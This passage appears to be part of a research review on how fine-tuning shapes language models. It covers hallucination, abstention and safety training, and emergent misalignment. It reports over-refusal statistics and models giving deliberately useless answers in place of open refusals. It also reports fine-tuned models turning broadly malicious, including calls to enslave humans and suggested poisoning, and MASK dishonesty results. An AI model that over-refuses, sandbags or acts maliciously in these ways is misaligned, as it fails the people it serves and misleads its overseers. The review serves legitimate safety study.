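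Rewards can have the same effect. In a multiple-choice version, Kang and colleagues gave a model +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. A random guess among four options earns 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75 on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, which made guessing the better policy, but abstained when abstaining scored 0. A scoring rule that penalizes "I don't know" as heavily as an error therefore teaches guessing, even if nobody writes guesses as training answers.

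### Damage to what the model already knew

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that training a model to answer questions beyond its knowledge also makes its other answers less accurate. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on 6,142 factual questions with correct answers and varied the share that the model could not have answered before training. They counted a fact as unknown only if all 170 answers they sampled from the model beforehand were wrong.

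The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the best validation score, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm. After 50 passes, the model had memorized them, and they had done a lot of harm. On questions that the model had consistently answered correctly before fine-tuning, a version trained only on unknown facts scored 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% at the end. A version trained only on well-known facts scored 98.7% and 98.4%.

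Gekhman and colleagues summarized the results for all their training mixtures with a linear fit:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here k and u are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has fitted, each divided by the size of the training set. On seven kinds of question that never appeared in training, the coefficients were smaller (3.2 and −3.0) but had the same signs. So learning where unfamiliar places are located could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues took the effect on these new kinds of question as evidence that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers it had no grounds for.

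*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares an author with the earlier work, favours a different explanation. The researchers first reproduced the damage in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, whose accuracy on other well-known facts fell by about 15 points from its peak. They then trained the model on invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the harm came only from practising answers the model had no basis for, both kinds of name should have caused it.

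With a million new facts, the name-like places lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, and the identifiers lowered it by no more than 4. In a run with 10,000 facts, Kaplan and colleagues added two kinds of hybrid name. Accuracy fell by 2.1 points with identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 with the two hybrids, and 10.3 with name-like places. The drop was larger for groups whose internal representations were more similar to those of real cities.

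Their explanation treats the model's memory as a store of keys and values, much as knowledge-editing methods do. One training step on a new subject j changes the score of answer y for an old subject h by approximately

$$\delta_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j\rangle \cdot \langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

where η is the learning rate, u_y is the output direction for answer y, a_j is the new subject's answer, and ū_j is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects' keys. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes the model toward placing Milan in Greece too, because the two names have similar keys.

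If this is right, the damage is avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the predictions of an earlier copy of the model, which reduced the loss from 15 points to about 2 while the model still learned nearly all the new facts. But they measured only questions the model had been able to answer, so their results don't rule out a guessing habit like the one Kang and colleagues found on questions a model could not answer.

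### Losing an existing "I don't know"

Most released assistants have already had some training in admitting ignorance, and learning new facts can undo it. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAT*, fine-tuned two such models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on either invented facts or news from the first half of 2025. Both had reliably admitted ignorance beforehand. After ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, human judges found no adequate admissions of ignorance on a separate set of unanswerable questions, whichever model and dataset they looked at. With LoRA, the rate was at most 15%. One model, asked whose death Kevin Farrell announced on April 21, 2025, replied "Ringo Starr's". (It was Pope Francis's, which happened after the model's knowledge cutoff.)

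The news items were real, so training on falsehoods can't explain the loss of "I don't know" answers. It is less clear whether the unfamiliarity of the facts caused it. Shen and colleagues had no control trained on questions the models could already answer, and a training set that gives every question a short, direct answer might discourage models from admitting ignorance whether or not its facts are familiar.

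Their remedy changes only a fifth of the weights. It also replaces the subject of each training question with an invented one and penalizes the model if its response to the altered question drifts from the original model's. The model learns the new fact about one person while staying ignorant about the invented ones. With both parts in place, admissions of ignorance stayed at 95% or higher. In the one setting where they tested each part separately, the rate was 63% with the altered questions alone and 81% with the restricted weights alone.

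### Cutting the training data to fit the model

Another approach is to remove whatever the model doesn't know from the training answers. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) does this for ordinary instruction data, where one reply may contain a dozen facts. Its method, Recall Rewrite, splits each reply into separate claims and writes five questions about every claim that requires factual knowledge. The untrained model answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradictory one. Another language model then rewrites the reply without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

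With Qwen3-4B, about 79% of the factual claims remained after the rewriting. The model trained on the rewritten data was then asked for biographies of 500 people. It refused 252 of them, compared with 4 after standard fine-tuning. In the biographies it did write, the evidence supported 56.2% of the claims, compared with 36.0% after standard fine-tuning. On WildHalu, which covers a broader set of 500 subjects, the share of supported claims rose from 76.6% to 84.2%.

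The most informative experiment holds the refusals fixed. Becker and colleagues built three training sets with the same prompts and the same 302 refusals, and changed only the share of known claims in the other replies. When all the factual claims were known, the model refused 214 biographies. When half were known it refused 13, and when none were it refused 4. This agrees with the result from Kang and colleagues' third version, in a more realistic setting. Refusals teach a model little about its own limits if the rest of the training data reward it for exceeding them. (The replies in the first set also contained more claims on average, which the experiment did not control.)

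UnknownBench tests whether models refuse the right questions. It pairs answerable questions with unanswerable ones that have false premises or mention things that don't exist. Becker and colleagues report precision and recall. The two classes are equal in size, so the rate of false refusals can be calculated from those figures.

| Question set | Unanswerable questions refused: standard | Unanswerable questions refused: Recall Rewrite | Answerable questions refused: standard | Answerable questions refused: Recall Rewrite |
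|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | 56.6% | 64.1% | 12% | 23% |
| Invented concepts | 43.9% | 66.3% | 12% | 27% |
| Questions with nouns replaced | 50.7% | 79.1% | 24% | 47% |

False refusals roughly doubled on every set. Some may be honest, since a model of this size can't answer every answerable question. Others plainly don't come from a lack of knowledge. On an instruction-following test, the model refused 30 of 541 prompts, most of them requests for creative writing. Training a model to abstain can therefore cause something like the over-refusal of harmless requests known from safety training.

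A gentler method weights training examples by how well the model knows them. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) reports that this kept accuracy close to standard fine-tuning and improved the model's ability to say "I don't know", including on kinds of questions outside the training data.

### Errors that abstention training misses

All these methods rely on the model having some internal sign of its ignorance. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that there may be hardly any such sign when a wrong answer draws on something the model has learned about the subject. A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago, for example, is using a real association between the two, but the wrong one for the question. In contrast, a model that has never come across Brenda Johnston might complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of"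 with "Portland", a guess that depends very little on her name.

They separated the two kinds of error by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model produces its answer. They called an error "associated" if this changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama 3 8B made 7,381 unassociated errors and 1,406 associated ones on 12,293 questions. The associated errors were concentrated among well-known subjects, so they may make up a larger share of the mistakes users see.

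Cheang and colleagues then trained the model to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors, while keeping its original answers to 1,000 questions it got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors. It refused only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among questions it had previously answered correctly, so the training did not teach it to distinguish associated errors from correct answers. Training on associated errors instead was little better. The model then refused 33% of new questions that had led to associated errors and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated ones.

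The geometry of the activations just before the model answers explains this. In unassociated errors, little information arrives from the subject's name, so the activations mostly reflect the wording of the question and look alike across unknown people. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.5 by layer 25. The model can learn to refuse when activations fall in this cluster, and the refusal then applies to new cases. In associated errors, information about each subject moves the activations in a different direction, and the similarity falls to about 0.2, the same as for correct answers. Associated errors and correct answers also occupy much the same region. A model that learns to refuse one associated error therefore has no common feature for extending the refusal to others, and any feature that covered many of them would also cover correct answers.

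The boundary between the two kinds is a single cut-off on a continuous scale, so the exact percentages depend on where it falls. But *Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result by sorting errors by the model's confidence. The paper defines a "delusion" as a wrong answer that the model is more confident in than its average correct answer. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, delusions made up between 20% and 69% of all errors, depending on how confidence was measured, so the size of the category is very uncertain. The findings about behaviour were more consistent. After fine-tuning with "I don't know" in place of wrong answers, models still refused less often on questions that had led to delusions than on those that had led to other errors. Models were also more likely to stand by delusions when asked to reconsider.

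No experiment has checked whether confident errors and associated errors are the same errors, though Cheang and colleagues found that the model spreads its probability over fewer options when it makes associated errors. Both kinds of error may also share a cause with the interference that Kaplan and colleagues describe. In a dataset about fictional entities, Xu and colleagues found that each confident error had on average 27 training questions with similar wording and the same answer. Removing such near-duplicates cut confident errors from 0.7% of all answers to 0.1%. When they added false answers to the training data, confident errors increased faster if the false answers agreed with one another than if they were scattered.

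For these errors, outside evidence works better than more refusals. When Xu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B relevant passages to read, confident errors fell from 7.3% to 2.6% of answers. Accuracy also rose from 69.3% to 88.2%, so the drop in errors did not come from withholding answers.

### What abstention costs

A model trained to abstain may withhold answers it could have given. Gekhman and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of this loss with the harm from guessing. They took a training set in which the model knew the answers to half the questions, and replaced the correct answers to the other half with "I don't know". The table converts their results into outcomes per 100 test questions.

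| Target for unknown questions | Length of training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Early stop | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| Correct answer | 50 passes | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Early stop | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

At the early stop, the model trained to say "I don't know" gave 6.7 fewer correct answers and 34.6 fewer wrong ones than the model trained to answer. After 50 passes, the differences were 4.4 and 40, which favored abstaining even more, because the model trained to answer had by then lost some of its knowledge. Only about 33% of the test questions were originally classified as unknown, so the abstaining model declined at least some questions that it could sometimes have answered.

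Recall Rewrite loses more supported claims for each unsupported claim it removes when the model knows the subject well. Based on the percentages that Becker and colleagues report, it removed about 7,000 unsupported claims from the biographies and lost 2,500 supported ones. On WildHalu, where most of the model's claims were already right, it removed about 1,300 unsupported claims and lost 1,900 supported ones.

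A model can also guess less without refusing more. UNIT-cut, an older method in the same comparison, deletes claims that the model considers improbable and adds hardly any refusals. It removed about 2,900 unsupported claims from the biographies and lost only 18 supported ones. On WildHalu, it removed about 600 unsupported claims, and the number of supported ones rose slightly. Kang and colleagues found something similar when they rewarded Llama 2 for correct facts in biographies and plot summaries, using a reward designed not to overrate unfamiliar claims. The model left out doubtful details and stated at least as many true facts as before, with far fewer false ones. But omitting details can't replace saying "I don't know" when a question asks for a single answer, and UNIT-cut did not consistently improve refusals on UnknownBench. On questions about invented concepts, it refused 37.7% of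 the unanswerable ones, while standard fine-tuning refused 43.9%.

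## Training a model to decline harmful requests

Unlike abstention training, which teaches a model to refuse when it doesn't know the answer, safety training teaches it to withhold things it knows because of what a user might do with them. Safety training also affects the model's behavior beyond its response to dangerous requests.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

A model trained to refuse "How do I blow up a house?" may also refuse "How do I blow up a balloon?" Researchers call this over-refusal, or false refusal, and measure it with harmless questions that contain alarming words. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) traced much of it to the stock refusal sentence that opens a typical safety-training reply, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that request". The rest of the reply gives reasons for refusing, such as the danger or illegality of the act.

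Kim and Kim used a language model to separate the refusal sentence from the reasons in 256 safety replies. They then fine-tuned four models on the refusal sentence alone, the reasons alone, or both, keeping the requests and 1,024 ordinary instructions the same. The four were base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, so their refusals came largely from these examples. The table shows the percentage of harmless requests from two test sets, XSTest-Safe and OKTest, that each version refused.

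| Safety replies in training | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence and reasons | 60 | 48 | 52 | 53 |
| Refusal sentence only | 54 | 45 | 46 | 58 |
| Reasons only | 35 | 24 | 32 | 29 |
| First sentence of the reasons only | 31 | 28 | 34 | 26 |
| "Thank you for asking!" and reasons | 55 | 48 | 45 | 35 |

Training on the reasons alone caused far fewer false refusals. They stayed low even when Kim and Kim kept only the first sentence of each explanation (fourth row), which is about as long as a refusal sentence. The difference therefore isn't explained by refusal sentences being much shorter than full explanations. All the percentages are probably higher than a user would report, because the scoring counts a helpful answer as a refusal if it includes a disclaimer or an ethical caution.

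Leaving out the refusal sentence made the models slightly less safe. On AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, no version in the first three rows complied more than 5% of the time. On a second set, MaliciousInstruct, models trained on reasons alone complied with 3% to 6% of requests, compared with 0% to 2% for those trained on the refusal sentence alone. With 512 safety examples instead of 256, compliance after training on reasons reached 12% for Mistral and 11% for Gemma, but it fell back to 4% for both with 2,048. Against jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request, training on reasons alone worked about as well as training on both parts.

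The last row of the table suggests that the meaning of the refusal sentence explains only part of the rise in false refusals. Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every set of reasons, and false refusals rose again. Compared with "reasons only", this phrase raised false refusals as much as the refusal sentence did in Mistral, about 80% as much in Llama, 65% in Gemma and 25% in Qwen. A fixed opening seems to let the model learn to link alarming words directly to a set reply. When Kim and Kim replaced the single refusal sentence with 15 differently worded ones, Llama's false refusals fell from 60% to 45%, still above the 35% for reasons alone. Moving the refusal sentence to the end of the reply brought them down to 44%.

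Kim and Kim also looked at which word in each harmless question most affected the start of Llama's reply. After training on both parts, the most influential word was an alarming one, such as "kill", in 48 of 79 questions, and one that mattered to the meaning in only 7. After training on reasons alone, it was a word that mattered to the meaning in 78 of the 79.

The effect weakens as requests look less dangerous. The entropy of a reply's first word measures how uncertain the model is about how to begin. Compared with training on reasons alone, training on both parts lowered Llama's entropy by 1.07 on harmful requests, 0.59 on harmless requests with alarming words, and 0.14 on ordinary instructions.

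In another experiment, Kim and Kim attached the refusal sentence only to training requests containing one chosen word, about 51 of the 256. With "drug" as the chosen word, Llama's compliance with harmless questions about drugs fell from 80% to 70%. Kim and Kim describe the effect on other words as small, but some of the drops they report look larger. Llama's compliance with harmless questions about money fell from 60% to 42% whichever of the other four words they chose. Gemma's average compliance across all five words fell from 67% to between 54% and 60%. With only 50 test questions per word, single differences are unreliable, but refusals do seem to spread somewhat beyond the word that triggers them. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) found that removing a model's refusals in one area also lowers them in others.

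More refusal training can make over-refusal worse. When safety examples increased from 256 to 2,048, Llama's false refusal rate rose from 54% to 82% after training on the refusal sentence alone, but stayed at about 34% after training on reasons. Qwen's rose from 58% to 81% with the refusal sentence alone and from 29% to 44% with reasons. Rates this high are avoidable. Meta's assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 17% of the same harmless questions while complying with at most 7% of the harmful ones. Its training was far larger and more varied than Kim and Kim's, which probably explains much of the difference.

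### What carries over from the base model

Over-refusal changes a model's behaviour, but the model could still separate true from false as well as before. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training is everything developers do to turn a base model into an assistant, including training it to refuse. For Llama 3.1 8B, the paper covers the base model, Meta's finished assistant, and a separate assistant that other researchers fine-tuned from the same base.

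The researchers used Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-averages method to compute a truth direction in each model. They then used the base model's direction to classify the finished assistant's activations on six sets of statements, on subjects from cities to chemical elements. Accuracy ranged from 81% to 99%, and was between 2.3 points below and 3.8 points above that of a probe built on the assistant itself.

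The direction also still influenced the model's answers. On a scale where 1 means that adding or subtracting the direction completely reverses the model's verdicts, the assistant's direction scored between 0.62 and 0.88. The base model's direction scored within 0.04 of the assistant's on every set.

Du and colleagues built a refusal direction, r, in the same way, from harmful and harmless requests. To make a model refuse, they added r to its activations, and to stop it refusing, they removed whatever part of the activations lay along r:

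$$h \leftarrow h + r \qquad\text{or}\qquad h \leftarrow h - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}h$$

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1. The table shows how often the finished assistant refused after each change.

| Source of the refusal direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it (%) | Harmless requests refused after adding it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the model | 98 | 0 |
| The assistant itself | 1 | 100 |
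| The separately trained assistant | 36 | 98 |
| The base model | 95 | 8 |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect on the finished assistant, but the direction from the separately trained assistant had a large effect. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. However, the base direction was weak even in the base model, where removing it lowered refusals of harmful requests only from 21% to 17%. Because the base model refused so rarely, its direction may represent the subject of a request more than a decision to refuse. The base direction also worked better in the separately trained assistant, where adding it raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 85%.

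These results suggest that developers can add refusal without altering how the model represents truth, at least for plain factual statements. They don't isolate the effect of refusal training, because post-training also includes many helpful and accurate answers, which might offset any harm from refusal training. A cleaner test would apply the same probes to models like Kim and Kim's, which differ only in their safety replies.

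Post-training did change one aspect of how the models represent facts. When Du and colleagues copied activations for a true statement from the base model into the assistant, the assistant almost always treated a false statement as true. Copying from the assistant into the base model often failed to have this effect. The assistant therefore could still use the old representations but had also developed new ones. An intact truth direction is no evidence that what the model tells users matches what it represents as true.

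### Shared components for truthfulness and refusal

Experiments on making models more truthful provide evidence against a clean separation between truthfulness and refusal. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) tested two existing methods that adjust a model's activations as it answers. Both made Llama 3 8B more accurate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, but also more likely to comply with harmful requests.

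To find out why, they fine-tuned the model on wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, using a form of LoRA restricted to learning a single direction. Steering the model along this direction made it less accurate, while steering it the opposite way made it more accurate but weakened its refusals.

| Steering strength (negative is away from wrong answers) | Harmful AdvBench requests that succeeded (%) | TruthfulQA accuracy (%) |
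|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 10.7 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 14.4 |
| −1 | 1.2 | 13.8 |
| −2 | 2.2 | 15.6 |
| −3 | 27.9 | 20.2 |
| −5 | 74.8 | 26.1 |

Mahmoud and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible, the small units that move information between words. They switched off one head at a time and measured how much the log-probability of a right and a wrong answer fell. The difference gives each head a score:

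$$C = I^{\text{wrong}} - I^{\text{right}}$$

where I is the fall in log-probability for that answer. A head with a positive score supports the wrong answer. The same calculation, with refusals and harmful replies in place of right and wrong answers, identifies the heads that support refusal. Many heads appeared on both lists. Disabling the effect of 20 shared heads made the model much more likely to comply with harmful requests, although disabling heads chosen for supporting refusal should do that whatever else they support.

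Mahmoud and colleagues take the overlap to mean that making a model more truthful weakens its refusals. Their steering may instead make the model more willing to answer anything. Their own example of a "truthful" reply suggests this, because it answers a loaded question about race and crime with figures that look invented. The reply gives rates of 3,444.6, 5,444.6, 2,444.9 and 1,344.9 per 100,000 people for four groups, and the digits are too similar to be plausible.

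The overlap does not contradict the findings of Du and colleagues, because one attention head can carry several kinds of information in different directions. The remedy that Mahmoud and colleagues propose depends on this. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into more interpretable features, to find the features specific to refusal in the shared heads. During later fine-tuning, they remove from each weight update, g, the part that would disturb those features:

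$$g^{\perp} = g - \Pi_{\text{refusal}}(g)$$

Ordinary LoRA training on common-sense questions raised the success rate of harmful AdvBench requests from 0.77% to 2.88%. With the refusal features protected, the rate was 0.58%. The protected model's score on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA rose from 34.8% before training to 36.5%. Refusal and truthfulness can therefore share attention heads and still be separable, and training that ignores the overlap can damage one while changing the other.

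All these experiments changed truthfulness and observed the effect on refusal. Mahmoud and colleagues also argue that heavy safety training suppresses a model's knowledge, but testing that claim would require the opposite experiment: adding refusal training and measuring truthfulness.

### The evasion hypothesis

Emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code can make a model malicious in general, suggests the more serious possibility that training on refusals makes a model inclined to oppose its users or evade their questions. Either trait would make refusals more probable, so training would reinforce it just as it reinforces a narrow rule against helping with explosives. One commentator has proposed testing for these traits by comparing an ordinary model, a refusal-trained one, and a much more heavily refusal-trained one on questions designed to reveal them.

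Some refusals of harmless requests look evasive. Kim and Kim trained a model on refusal sentences and reasons. When asked for the best way to fix a cracked pipe, it apologized and replied that it had no "physical capabilities to fix pipes or cracks", which was true but didn't help a user who wanted advice. The model trained on reasons that began with "Thank you for asking!" also avoided the question, by recommending a plumber. Since training on a polite phrase can produce much the same behaviour, over-refusal is weak evidence that a model has learned to oppose people. A simpler explanation for most of it is that the model has learned to respond to alarming words with a fixed reply.

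A false excuse would be better evidence, and models' internal workings suggest how one might arise. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 sets of closely matched requests. One request in a set might ask for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, where the model should say it doesn't know, and another for the number of a real private person, where it should decline. The other two requests in each set were similar but answerable.

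Son and colleagues compared how activations in six models shift from their values on answerable requests when a request calls for declining and when it calls for a statement of ignorance. The two shifts had similar directions in every model, with peak cosine similarities between 0.70 and 0.79. A classifier trained to recognize requests that call for declining also recognized those that call for a statement of ignorance, with 81% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on requests that call for a statement of ignorance recognized those that call for declining with only 58% to 63% accuracy. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and determines the reason in later layers.

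If so, training a model to decline may also make it more likely to claim ignorance, including about things it knows. Son and colleagues did not test this, but they found that models trained first to decline harmful requests and then to admit ignorance answered far fewer factual questions correctly and lost general ability. Training in the reverse order avoided this.

*Strategic Dishonesty* (2025) reports that some models give deliberately useless answers instead of openly refusing. Such answers are dishonest rather than merely evasive, but their existence doesn't show that training on honest refusals produced them.

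No published experiment appears to have trained models either to decline or to answer falsely on the same questions and then compared their honesty elsewhere. Models censored on political subjects both refuse and state falsehoods, but they don't provide a controlled comparison. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) compares models trained on refusals with one trained on answers, but it measures safety rather than honesty, and a model that refuses everything would pass all its safety tests. The answers also had 1,000 different wordings, while the two sets of refusals had 1 and 154. The paper therefore treats the comparison as unresolved and recommends generating a differently worded refusal for each question.

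Studies of trained falsehood usually use good answers, rather than refusals, as the control. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues compare false answers with true ones. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, replaces bad medical advice with corrected answers written under instructions to give substantive advice rather than a referral. Those instructions exclude anything close to a refusal.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026) presents a benchmark that can measure the result. It scores deception separately from seven other kinds of misconduct, on subjects outside the training data. It excludes refusals from the deception rate and reports them separately, so a model can't appear honest just by declining every question, as it could on the MASK test.

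### Developers' policies on refusing

Without that experiment, developers have to rely on theory and their own experience. Anthropic trains its models with *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character it wants them to have. According to the constitution, training even a quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on a model's understanding of who it is. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics, even in unusual cases where this doesn't serve the person, might come to see itself as more concerned with avoiding blame than with helping.

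Anthropic therefore prefers to explain its reasons to the model, hoping it will apply broad principles in new situations, though the company acknowledges that specific rules make a model more predictable. This is the persona account applied to refusals, and the constitution presents it as the company's current understanding rather than an experimental result. Kim and Kim's results are compatible with it, since the models that learned from reasons were better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. They did better still when the reasons named the requested act, with Llama refusing 25% of harmless requests, compared with 37% when the reasons mentioned only "this kind of behavior". But the effect of "Thank you for asking!" is harder to explain in terms of character.

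The constitution also allows Claude to decline without giving its reasons, but Claude should be open that it isn't helping, as a "transparent conscientious objector", and should not give a deliberately worse answer while implying that it is its best. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi considers such openness a good rule for people too. The policy rules out the useless answers described above, and it is consistent with the prediction by Marks and colleagues that training a model to deny a secret harms its honesty more than training it to decline openly.

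OpenAI has moved away from outright refusals for a different reason. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that training a model either to comply fully or to refuse makes it brittle when a user's intent is unclear. They give the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, who might be planning a celebration or building a bomb. The newer approach bases training on the safety of the reply instead of the user's intent, and rewards the model for being as helpful as the safety policy allows. The model can then give general information and leave out details that would enable harm.

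OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 reasoning model was safer and more helpful than o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, and that its remaining safety failures were less severe. The two models differ in many other ways, but OpenAI reports the same improvements in internal experiments that controlled for those differences. These results measure safety and helpfulness, so they don't show how the change in training affected honesty.

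When a model refuses, it is clear that it has withheld something, but a user may mistake a safe, partial answer for everything the model knows. By Anthropic's standard, such an answer is honest only if the model makes clear that it is holding something back. The training method Kim and Kim prefer has a milder form of this problem. When asked how to blow up a house, their model lists the dangers and legal consequences without stating that it is refusing, though few users would fail to realize that it is.

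## Wrong or harmful answers in one field and misconduct in others

Refusal training mostly affects requests that resemble those in its data, but training on bad answers can change a model's conduct on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research organisation, found this by accident in early 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, to write insecure code, and it began producing claims that AI should enslave humans.

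### Insecure code and its controls

According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the training data were 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw but was not labelled as insecure. When the researchers then asked the model about other subjects, it gave clearly malicious answers 20% of the time on a short selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. When they posed as someone who had had enough of their husband, it suggested muffins laced with antifreeze. Without this training, GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

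*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls from the original work. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests to give a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching. Neither control model misbehaved broadly on the standard questions.

The researchers also tested a "jailbroken" model, fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests. It gave malicious answers to innocuous questions such as "What's your wish?" much less often than the insecure-code model, so removing a model's refusals is not enough to produce the effect.

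Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment in four model families and scored each model's answers for alignment from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1 scored 93.6 after training on secure code and 41.9 after training on insecure code. Qwen3 scored 93.1 before fine-tuning, 82.1 after secure code and 61.0 after insecure code, so secure code lowered its score about a third as much as insecure code did.

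Training on bad advice causes misalignment in other fields at least as effectively as training on bad code. Researchers at Imperial College London trained models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports, and the models gave malicious answers up to 40% of the time. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) extended the list to eight fields, including law, car maintenance, mathematics and science. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions for each field, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on wrong answers in any of the fields, slightly more so when the errors were subtle, but not after training on correct answers. After training on wrong car advice, the model's suggestions for making money quickly included robbing a bank and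 starting a Ponzi scheme.

A model can become misaligned even when nobody writes the bad answers it learns from. Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate replies, and it became misaligned too. The reward is only a number, so the model can't have picked up malice from the wording of someone else's text.

### A loss of inhibitions?

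*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* proposes instead that fine-tuning undoes the controls OpenAI added and the model reverts towards a raw text predictor. If so, the bad answers only weaken the model's earlier safety training and teach it nothing.

The jailbroken model is evidence against this reading, and so is an experiment with a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on wrong advice made that model about as misaligned as the ordinary version, even though it had no refusal training to undo. (It scored 7% on the misalignment measure before the fine-tuning, because of a few narrow faults.) The result doesn't completely rule out the reading, since helpful-only models have had plenty of other training that fine-tuning could undo.

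With training by reward, however, helpful-only o3-mini became substantially more misaligned than the version trained to refuse. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's starting behaviour matters more when it learns from its own outputs. This is one of the few experiments that combine refusal training and trained falsehood, and the refusal training seems to have offered some protection.

### Dishonesty measured directly

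Suggesting a Ponzi scheme is bad conduct but not necessarily a lie. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested honesty directly in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen models on equal-sized sets of correct, subtly wrong and severely wrong answers in code, mathematics and medicine. They then ran three parts of MASK, the test of honesty under pressure, where higher scores mean greater honesty.

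Training Llama on wrong mathematics lowered its score on the "provided facts" part from 56.9 to 34.3, and training it on wrong medical answers lowered the score from 55.1 to 38.0. Training on insecure code lowered its "disinformation" score from 71.2 to 36.8, but training on wrong mathematics raised that score. Hu and colleagues treat this increase as an exception to the trend, but their results for the Qwen models make that explanation hard to accept. Each cell below gives the score after training on correct answers, then after training on severely wrong ones.

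| Training field | Qwen2.5 7B: provided facts | Qwen2.5 7B: disinformation | Qwen3 32B: provided facts | Qwen3 32B: disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 43.1 → 53.3 | 44.8 → 48.0 | 35.4 → 28.5 | 33.6 → 16.8 |
| Mathematics | 62.8 → 36.5 | 47.2 → 46.4 | 37.6 → 20.1 | 36.8 → 88.0 |
| Medicine | 74.5 → 32.5 | 85.6 → 98.4 | 19.8 → 27.0 | 75.2 → 100.0 |
| Finance | 64.2 → 18.3 | not tested | 39.1 → 12.8 | not tested |
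| Law | 65.7 → 16.8 | not tested | 39.1 → 9.5 | not tested |

(The 19.8 may be a misprint, because the same figure appears for that model on the statistics part of the test.)

The disinformation score rose in four of the six Qwen comparisons. Since MASK does not count evasion as lying, the models may have scored well because they stopped doing what the prompt asked. Training on correct medical answers alone raised Qwen2.5's disinformation score from 44.1 to 85.6, which suggests that the form of the medical data mattered more than its truth.

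The provided-facts results are more convincing. Scores fell in all three models after training on wrong mathematics answers, and fell furthest after training on wrong answers about finance and law. Llama's score fell from 49.3 to 15.0 after the finance training and from 52.6 to 11.7 after the law training.

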